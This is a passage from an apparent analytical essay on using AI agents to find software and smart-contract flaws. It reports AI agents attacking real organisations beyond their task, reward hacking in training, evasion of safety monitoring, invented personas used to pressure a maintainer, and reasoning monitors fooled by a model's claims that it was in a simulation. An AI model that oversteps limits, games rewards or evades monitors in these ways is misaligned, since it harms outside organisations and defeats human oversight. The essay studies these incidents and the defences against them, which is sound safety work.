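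A scan of OpenAI's actual scoring would have ranked that simple cheat first but given no reason to expect an attack on another company. Some of the agents that Zheng and colleagues studied made similar mistakes. A forecaster therefore has to consider both how the verifier works and what the optimizer believes about it.

### The impossible tasks

Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's developers estimate 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit through the specified flaw. These targets were included by accident, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets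 were also more likely to join the board.

Models in earlier studies also cheated more when honest rewards were scarce. But the impossible task explains only why agents looked for another route, not why they were willing to carry out the attack. The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. At least one agent refused to take part. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

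### The incidents with Claude models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, ran the test environments. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environments connected, so the models did not need to escape.

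| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real and continued, in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Decided that it was still in a simulation and continued |
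| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. It later changed its mind, writing in a fuller assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and added evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

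According to the fuller assessment, the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The assessment also adds a fourth incident that the first search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems in January 2026. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported its own incident on August 4. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of its 35 runs.

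In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Some prompts wrongly made the exercise look unsolvable within its limits. But in some runs the agents went outside those limits even though they had everything they needed to solve it, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation.

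Agents also cooperated in AISI's exercise, although they didn't have OpenAI's shared server. One left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) reported the same day that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI also described a case from Irregular's tests in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 had made the same kind of mistake, so one company's incident could have served as a forecast for the other.

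### What the tests before release had missed

The research group Epoch AI argues that earlier tests of hacking ability gave good reason to expect that models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but were not enough to predict its details. The tests were much less informative about whether models would carry out such an attack. Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

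Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it's unclear how they would act on a real system. The new test also has the same weakness as BenchJack's eight classes of flaw, because its makers built it from an incident they already knew about.

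Outside its audits, Anthropic also added a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape, the classifier blocks the action and ends the task. The company also put its high-risk tests under stronger isolation and paused some of its training environments until people had reviewed them.

### Does cheating in training lead to harmful action?

Both companies suspect that training contributed. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that its research model had produced in training and found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had both become more common over time. Training had sometimes rewarded both. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it obtained the hidden original and received full reward for a copy. In terms of the exposure formula, the model began the ExploitGym runs with a raised propensity.

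OpenAI's review can't show that the rewarded cheating caused the later attack, because other things also changed during training. Anthropic tested the link directly in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026) and summarised the experiment in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The researchers trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. They then placed it in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face and AISI incidents.

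The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated systems inside and outside the company. It would also tamper with its own reward, give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and evade safety monitoring so it could cheat. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that cheating can carry over into harmful action. It is weaker evidence of how much a few flawed environments matter in an ordinary training run, because the experiment used only environments that were open to cheating. Anthropic flagged just over 10% of its production environments in an April review, and some of those had other faults. Another language model also simulated all the systems that the agent attacked. Good behaviour in such a simulation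 offers only limited reassurance, because Claude models had already attacked real systems.

The result also matters for training shadow agents. Biddulph's trial run, for example, could produce a searcher that is more willing to attack things outside its task, although asking openly for exploits might change what the model learns.

### Matching the optimizer without acting like it

An agent capable enough to stand in for a strong optimizer may also use the exploits it finds, as the optimizer would. But restricting the agent can make the forecast wrong. GPT-5.5 built 120 working exploits without filters and none with them, so a forecaster who used the filtered model would have wrongly reported that every target was safe.

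Restricting cooperation can also limit what a search finds. Wijk and colleagues think that the agents on the message board reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. To get results that would help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the task. An agent searching alone, even a very capable one, would probably have missed part of what the group found.

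A searcher that stops at the first boundary also finds less. It could have reported the flaws in OpenAI's package server, but not the route into Hugging Face, which depended on credentials and systems that agents found only after they had escaped. That loss is tolerable if the aim is to repair the test environment, since an agent that can't escape can't attack anyone else. It matters more for forecasting how much damage an escape would do.

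There is some evidence that the ability to find exploits and the willingness to use them don't always rise together, so the conflict may have a solution. EleutherAI's two models found the same share of exploits on request but used them at very different rates when nobody asked. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's commercial products.

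OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and does not report how many tasks the model still solved. If it solved as many as before, better instructions can keep a strong search agent within bounds. If it mostly stopped trying, the instructions worked much like the filters and would leave a forecaster with the same empty list of exploits.

### How the companies propose to contain the search

Anthropic now asks its testing partners to use something close to a shadow agent. Before an evaluation, the model about to be tested should look for weaknesses in the test environment, first by reading its configuration and then by trying to escape. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants this done under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The second seal is essential because the model may not obey the instruction to stop.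 OpenAI's agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw, and they put great effort into getting around that instruction.

OpenAI plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environments and is moving towards doing this continuously. It has also added separate layers of network isolation and expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. According to OpenAI, its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The METR and Redwood investigation did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs.

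Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution about monitors that rely on a model's reasoning. When Anthropic ran its new offline monitors on the records of its incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. AISI concludes more broadly that containment should hold even if a model tests its limits, and will now require a specific justification for giving agents internet access.

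Clearer instructions may still help. Anthropic tells partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the second statement, when false, can lead a model to treat everything it reaches as simulated. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 became significantly less likely to continue.

Anthropic and AISI also want evaluators to confirm that every task has a solution. Nobody can guarantee this for a shadow agent, because the system it searches may be secure. An agent with no exploit to find is in the same position as the ones that went looking elsewhere in July. Its task is then solvable only if reporting no flaws counts as success.

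## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for software flaws

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its models look for security flaws in public software. Each agent worked in a container that held a program and its source code and had no internet access. A short prompt asked it to find a security flaw. The agent read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It finished by either writing a bug report with a demonstration or reporting that there was no bug, which was also an acceptable result.

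Claude Mythos Preview was the strongest of these models. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026, but judged its hacking ability too dangerous for general release. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. More than 40 other organisations received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

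These agents come close to being shadow agents, and the optimizers are attackers and the models they use. Few attackers could have matched Mythos Preview in April, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The search was therefore a closer match for the attackers Anthropic expected soon than for those already active.

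### From random typing to language models

Automated flaw-finding began with random input. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1990), in *An empirical study of the reliability of UNIX utilities*, got the idea when a storm caused noise on a phone line that added stray characters to one author's commands. They then fed programs random characters on purpose, a method they named "fuzz", and crashed 25% to 33% of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tested. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA held a contest in which seven machines spent almost ten hours finding and patching flaws in specially written software, while looking for weaknesses in one another's copies (DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016)). Google Project Zero (2024) announced that its language-model agent Big Sleep had found its first real-world flaw, in the database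 engine SQLite. In a second DARPA contest, which ended in 2025, the competing systems found 54 of 63 flaws planted in real software and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task (DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025)). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Because DARPA knew how many flaws it had planted, it could calculate that the systems missed 14% of them. Nobody knows how many flaws exist in the software that Mythos Preview searched, so the share it missed can't be calculated.

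### Following the findings

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidates on November 2, 2026, which are distinct crashes or suspected flaws, counted before anyone checks them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, had received 5,087 reports, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

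Maintainers have received reports of about 31% of the confirmed flaws. Of the 5,087 reports sent to them, only 1,862 came from the group that the firms had confirmed. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review, which some maintainers had requested. Counting all 5,087 as confirmed flaws would wrongly put the share at about 85%.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
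| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reports sent after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reports sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The other 4,147 confirmed flaws had not been reported to maintainers through this process. Some won't need to be, since the firms also count a flaw as confirmed if somebody has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. But Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have many confirmed flaws they haven't had the capacity to report.

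The 94.2% also doesn't necessarily hold for all the candidates. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity, so the reviewed group isn't a random sample. About 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor reported.

The models' severity ratings have held up less well than their claims that a flaw exists. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers had given exactly the same rating as Claude in 89% of 198 cases. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical and agreed that only 62.4% were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) looked at findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may know better than a model whether anyone can reach the faulty code in normal use.

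Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws in September, while the detailed list behind it showed 202. The security writer Bruce Schneier had objected in June that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). By November the dashboard named dozens of the flaws and the projects that contained them, so outsiders could check those cases but not the totals.

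### Why so few flaws have patches

The 629 known patches cover about 12% of the reports. In May the share was 6%, according to a copy of the dashboard's figures kept by Openwall (2026).

The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before Anthropic publishes a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself and probably misses some. Many maintainers are also overloaded, and several had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

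The first reason explains less now than it did in May. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May 22, only 39% of those flaws would have had a known patch more than five months later. The true share is probably lower, since some of the patches must be for later reports. Duplicates among the early reports could raise it a little. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates from its November totals. Unannounced patches would also raise it, but nobody outside the projects can tell by how much. However, a released patch protects only the people who install it.

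Organisations that own the code they search have moved much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product, using the less capable Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos Preview.

The search has created a stock of known but unfixed flaws in software that volunteers maintain. In June, Garrity (2026) estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidate flaws at its early pace. In the meantime, other people, including attackers, could find some of the same flaws themselves, or learn of them without searching by stealing the list.

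### What the partners found

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) classifies 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Including flaws from other sources, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

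Mozilla gives a high rating to certain kinds of crash because it assumes that somebody could exploit them with enough effort. It generally doesn't build exploits to check, which leaves its engineers more time to find and fix flaws. A flaw with a high rating may not be enough for an attack by itself, because Firefox has several layers of defence and an attacker usually needs a separate exploit for each.

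The agents' failures were also informative. Outside researchers had previously found several ways to escape the sandbox, the barrier that confines code from a web page, by altering shared objects in the browser's more privileged part. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default. According to the logs, the agents tried this route many times without success. Records of failed attempts can help designers see which defences hold, although another attacker might think of a route the agents didn't try.

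### A better attacker, but perhaps not a much better searcher

Anthropic says Mozilla fixed more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had in an earlier release with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla had also greatly improved the software that directs the models, so the increase can't all be attributed to the new model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found the same difficulty in the wider evidence. The review separates finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Tests by Carlini and colleagues also showed an improvement in exploitation. Given flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. AISI's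 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks.

The gain in finding flaws is harder to measure. Across 21 organisations, published high-severity and critical flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Those organisations had also begun spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) supports this explanation. Other leading models run through Cloudflare's search software found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack.

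The results from curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, were more modest. Other AI tools had already scanned its code, and Mythos Preview found one more low-severity security flaw. Its four other findings were not security flaws. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model searched better than earlier tools. Results from one program can't settle whether it does, because curl may have had few flaws left to find.

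Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area probably lies in fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. The claim about false positives is more convincing, because maintainers often disagreed with Claude's severity ratings. Fewer false positives also have practical value, since a working demonstration saves a maintainer from having to check whether a report is true. Measuring how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws would require giving it and an older model the same code, search software and budget.

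### Real flaws and likely targets

The firms' 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that were real, not the share that attackers exploited. As a forecast of what attackers will exploit, the findings have so far had very low precision. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that attackers are known to have used one of the 126 Project Glasswing flaws that had public identifiers.

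The real flaws that Anthropic chose to publicise differ greatly in their value to an attacker. One had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Another, 27 years old, let an attacker crash any machine running the operating system OpenBSD by connecting to it. Such a crash could interest someone who wants to disrupt a company, but it is little use for stealing data. A third was in software that isolates a cloud service's customers from one another, and Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit for it.

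Mythos Preview's skill at exploitation may therefore help a forecaster more than any improvement in its ability to find flaws. An agent that tries to exploit each flaw can show which ones it can use, although a failure shows only that this agent did not succeed within its budget. The forecaster also has to try flaws in combination, because Cloudflare found that the model could join several minor bugs into one serious exploit. A list that ranks each bug by its own severity could put an attacker's best route near the bottom.

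Even a perfect list of usable exploits wouldn't show what attackers want. Their choices depend on who runs the software, what those targets are worth and whether using a stolen password would be easier. These preferences correspond to the propensity of a model in training. A search of source code can't measure them, but evidence about attackers can sometimes supply the missing information. Google's *A summer of security* describes how, in 2025, the company's threat intelligence led Big Sleep to a flaw in SQLite that only attackers knew about. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* reports that hackers were preparing to exploit it.

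Slow patching of open-source software could help researchers learn which flaws attackers choose. Mozilla's fixes make this hard to learn for its 271 flaws, but most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to other maintainers have no known patch. Once Anthropic's findings are revealed, researchers could compare them with recorded attacks. Anthropic has published dated digital fingerprints of the findings, so researchers could check that nobody had added a flaw to the list afterwards.

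### Who should have the model

Carlini and colleagues argue for restricted access by comparing language models with fuzzers. When fuzzers came into wide use, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a standard tool for defenders. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too. Before then, attackers may gain more, since they need only one usable flaw while defenders have to write, test and install patches. Giving the model to defenders first is supposed to shorten that period.

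In May, Anthropic also thought that no company had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Mythos Preview sometimes refused risky requests on its own, but Cloudflare found these refusals inconsistent. In one case, it refused to look for flaws in a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, even though the code was the same.

Limiting access to the model mainly harms the defenders who are left out. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy research group IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. If attackers get a comparable model, a hospital or water company without one will be behind both the attackers and the better-connected defenders. In June, Anthropic acknowledged that the first group of participants had included too few organisations in power, water and healthcare. It added about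 150 organisations and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools.

Defenders without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they use, such as a browser or an operating system. Those fixes don't protect a utility's own control software or a hospital that can't easily update its machines. These defenders can search with public models, which seem to find many of the same flaws, but they get more false alarms and have fewer staff to check them.

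The model's skill at exploiting flaws, where its lead was clear, was a better reason to restrict access than its skill at finding them. It is uncertain how much the restriction improved safety. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which had similar scores on several benchmarks, without a catastrophe. Epoch AI answers that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests too easy to separate the two models. A head start also helps only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Mozilla did, but as far as anyone could tell, most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list had not by November.

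On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed for general release. On June 9 it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. In October Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, through which security professionals can apply to use its strongest models with fewer blocks. Members of Project Glasswing will move to one of these levels.

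Access now depends less on belonging to a chosen group and more on what a user asks for and whether Anthropic has approved them. This partly answers the objection about excluded defenders, because a small company can use a strong model for ordinary programming and apply for more access. But a defender who searches for flaws without approval may get an incomplete list. If safeguards interfere with the search, as OpenAI's filters did in the ExploitGym tests, it may find no flaws even when the software has some. An attacker using an unfiltered model would not have that limit.

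## Comparing search results with real attacks

Anthropic's findings in open-source software are hard to score as forecasts, because most of the flaws are still secret and attacks on them may go unnoticed. The comparison is easier for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Outsiders can see how much money a contract holds and can usually read its code, and a theft leaves a public record of its date and amount. In November 2025, for example, an attacker used a rounding error in the trading application Balancer to take more than $120 million.

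### The SCONE-bench backtest

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used such records to build SCONE-bench, a collection of 405 contracts that attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. Xiao and Killian did the work through MATS and Anthropic's fellowship programme. The researchers took the cases from DefiHackLabs, a public archive of scripts that reproduce past attacks. They left out thefts that relied on stolen keys or on tricking people, because an agent that reads code could not have carried them out.

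Each test has four steps:

1. The test software copies the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and runs the copy in a container.
2. The agent receives the contract's source code, details such as its balances, and a million units of the blockchain's own currency to trade with.
3. The agent has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that makes money from it.
4. The software runs the script. The attempt succeeds if the agent ends up at least 0.1 units richer, a threshold meant to exclude tiny trading profits.

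The agent's currencies include a million units of ether, worth billions of dollars, so it has far more capital than most thieves. This difference may matter less than it seems, because attackers can often borrow large sums for the length of a single transaction.

The researchers valued each exploit by multiplying the currency the agent gained by its exchange rate on the day of the real theft. By this measure, two agents that find the same flaw can get different results. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus also attacked many other pools of money with the same weakness.

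Ten models had eight attempts at each contract. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on a newer set of thefts in May 2026. The table shows both sets of results. The total of 34 in the second row comes from CyberInsider.

| Thefts tested | Models | Contracts exploited | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2020–2025 | Ten models combined | 207 of 405 (51%) | $550.1 million |
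| After March 1, 2025 | Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | 19 of 34 (56%) | $4.6 million |
| After June 1, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 13 of 20 (65%) | $3.7 million |
| Reported after January 1, 2026 | Mythos Preview | 12 of 12 (100%) | $35 million |

### Why the training cutoff matters

The dates in the lower rows follow the models' training cutoffs, when their training data ends. That data may include accounts of any theft before the cutoff, possibly even a working script from the archive, so a model could succeed by reproducing a memorized answer. For thefts after the cutoff, the model is closer to the position of a real forecaster, who has only information from before the attack.

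If the models had mostly been remembering, their success rate should have dropped on the later thefts. It was 56% on those and 51% on the whole set. This is reassuring, but with only 34 contracts in the later group, the true rate there could be from about 40% to 71%, so memory may still have helped somewhat with the older thefts. Xiao and colleagues also warn that some information about the later thefts could have reached the models, because attacks on smart contracts are so public.

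Mythos Preview's perfect result comes from an even smaller sample of 12 contracts. A model with a true success rate of 78% would exploit all 12 about one time in 20. The contracts also differ from those in the earlier test, so the rise from 56% to 100% isn't a precise measure of the improvement between models. Models can be compared more cleanly within the new set, where Mythos Preview took $15 million more than the next-best model and was the only one to exploit a contract called makina.

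Two thefts, from FPC and WebKeyDAO, account for 92% of the $4.6 million total. Without those two, the models would still have robbed half of the 34 contracts but taken only about $370,000. The success rate shows how many flaws a search misses, but a developer also needs the dollar amounts to judge what those misses could cost.

### Recall without precision

This backtest, a test on past events, estimates recall on known thefts under favourable conditions. The models are given a contract that has a usable flaw, while the original thief had to find one among millions. The test also counts any profitable exploit, even one that uses a different flaw from the thief's. The 56% is therefore the share of robbed contracts that the models could also rob, which may be higher than the share for which they found the thief's own method.

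SCONE-bench can't measure precision, because attackers robbed every contract in it. Suppose two search agents exploit the same 19 of the 34 contracts, so they get identical scores on the backtest. Both are then run on 10,000 contracts that nobody ever robs, and the first finds working exploits in 10 of them and the second in 1,000. Across both groups of contracts, the first agent's precision would be 19 of 29 (66%) and the second's would be 19 of 1,019 (2%).

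Each of those extra exploits would make money in the simulation, so none would be a false alarm in the usual sense. They would be exploits that no thief used, perhaps because no thief found them or because the contract held too little money. A forecaster needs to know which flaws thieves leave unexploited, and a collection of robbed contracts contains no examples of these.

Among 48 contracts robbed in 2025, Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's value had almost no relationship to how complex the contract's code was or how long it had been online. The value seemed to depend mainly on how much money the contract held. This helps in estimating the loss from a theft, but to show that thieves prefer contracts with more money, we would need to compare the robbed contracts with similar ones they left alone.

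EVMbench, a benchmark from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, can include a flaw even if nobody has exploited it. TechInformed reports that most of the flaws come from competitions to audit smart contracts for prizes. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives the total as 117, though coverage at the launch gave 120. Agents have to find flaws, fix them and exploit them on a local blockchain.

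According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the smart contract flaws and fixed 41.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for finding them, at 45.6%. These results date from February 2026, before Mythos Preview. They suggest that finding a flaw was then harder than exploiting it, so the exploitation score alone would overstate a search agent's ability.

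The 45.6% is recall against a list that human auditors made, so it depends on the quality of that list. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that public audit data often contains disputed and invalid findings, enough to change the order of a leaderboard. An agent would lose marks for rightly ignoring an invalid finding, and a real flaw that every auditor overlooked would not be on the list. EVMbench also can't show which flaws thieves would choose, because its reference list records what auditors reported.

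### A search of contracts with no known flaw

Xiao and colleagues also ran a search on contracts in which they knew of no flaws. They began with 9.4 million contracts added to the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had traded in September, had published source code, and had at least $1,000 available for trading. On October 3, 2025, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each had one attempt at every contract, again on simulated copies.

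Both models found the same two flaws. In one contract, a function that was supposed to estimate a user's rewards actually credited the user with tokens. In the other, anyone could collect fees meant for the creator of a token. The exploits were worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 per contract. An attacker would have made a profit of $218.

The researchers tried to reach the developers of the rewards contract but got no reply. While they were arranging a rescue with SEAL, a blockchain security group, an anonymous hacker independently withdrew the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the fee contract, and four days after the agents found its flaw, a thief used it to take about $1,000.

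This small search comes closer to testing a forecast than the backtest does. The agents identified the fee flaw before anyone was known to have used it, and they searched contracts that nobody had selected for having been robbed. If only the theft counts as a correct forecast, precision was one in two, but with two cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%. The rescue also ended the test for the rewards contract, as a patch would have, so nobody can know whether a thief would have used that flaw.

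Measuring recall would require a later count of thefts from the other 2,847 contracts. Because blockchain records are public, researchers could make that count for this search or a larger one. They would still need to decide what to do about the flaws in the meantime, since they may not be able to reach the developers who could fix them.

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 were publicly available, so anyone could have run a similar search for a few thousand dollars. This may help explain why other people found both flaws so quickly. Xiao and colleagues do not report whether the thief or the rescuer used AI.

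### What Big Sleep contributed

The SQLite flaw that Big Sleep helped Google find in 2025 (CVE-2025-6965) looks at first like a clearer success. Google announced the flaw that July and said attackers were about to use it.

Google's threat intelligence analysts had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day (a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) but couldn't tell which flaw it was. A Google spokesperson told The Record that the analysts passed on these "limited indicators" and that colleagues used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw.

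Google's own account, in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* (Joyce, 2025), also credits the combination of threat intelligence and the agent. Joyce, who led Google's threat intelligence work, wrote that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. This implies that the agent compared them, although Joyce doesn't describe its work step by step. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep".

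Big Sleep probably saved time, but if the agent had searched SQLite on its own, the results would have given no reason to expect attackers to exploit this flaw rather than another.

Outsiders can't confirm that Big Sleep found the same flaw the attackers had, because Google declined to describe the attackers or the traces they left. According to the record, the flaw became public on June 27, 2025, and SQLite versions from 3.50.2 onward are not affected. An April 2026 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a demonstration of the flaw but no active exploitation. The assessment would look the same whether Google had stopped the attack in time or the attackers had been preparing to use something else.

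The Big Sleep result is also a single published success. To estimate the method's reliability, researchers would need to know how often Big Sleep found nothing, or the wrong flaw, when analysts gave it similar traces.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

A search agent can forecast attacks only on flaws that attackers also find or learn about. Security researchers call independent discovery of the same flaw "rediscovery", and two studies from 2017 estimated different rates of it.

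RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits. It estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris searched records of more than 4,300 reported flaws in browsers and other software for those that more than one person had reported. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered within a year.

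The two studies counted different things, and two differences would make RAND's rate lower. First, RAND's researchers could see a rediscovery only if it became public, so they would have missed another group that found the flaw and kept it secret, whereas software companies' records include a second person's private report of the same flaw. Second, the companies' records cover flaws that people chose to report, which may be easier to find than the ones professional exploit developers keep for themselves.

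If outsiders knew of none of Anthropic's 4,147 confirmed but unreported flaws at the start, they would find about 240 of them in a year at RAND's rate and about 830 at a rate of 20%. Both rates come from a time when people did most of the searching, so they may be too low for flaws that a widely available model can find.

Evidence on whether AI searchers converge is limited. The two models in the smart contract search found exactly the same flaws, but only two of them, and both models had the same tools and instructions. Cloudflare found that other leading models caught a fair number of the bugs Mythos Preview found, which also suggests convergence.

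Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports a much lower figure from the security company Contrast Security. The 5% could mean that different tools find mostly different flaws, or that they raise different false alarms. Suppose two tools each report 100 findings, and both find the same 10 real flaws. If their other 90 findings are all false and don't overlap, the tools agree on 10 of 190 distinct findings, or about 5%, even though they agree on all the real flaws that either one found.

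To measure how much attackers' and defenders' tools converge, researchers would need to compare only confirmed flaws and vary the models and the search software separately. BenchJack and BenchShield used the same model and still found very different shares of the flaws that agents exploited in benchmarks.

### AI-found flaws and later attacks

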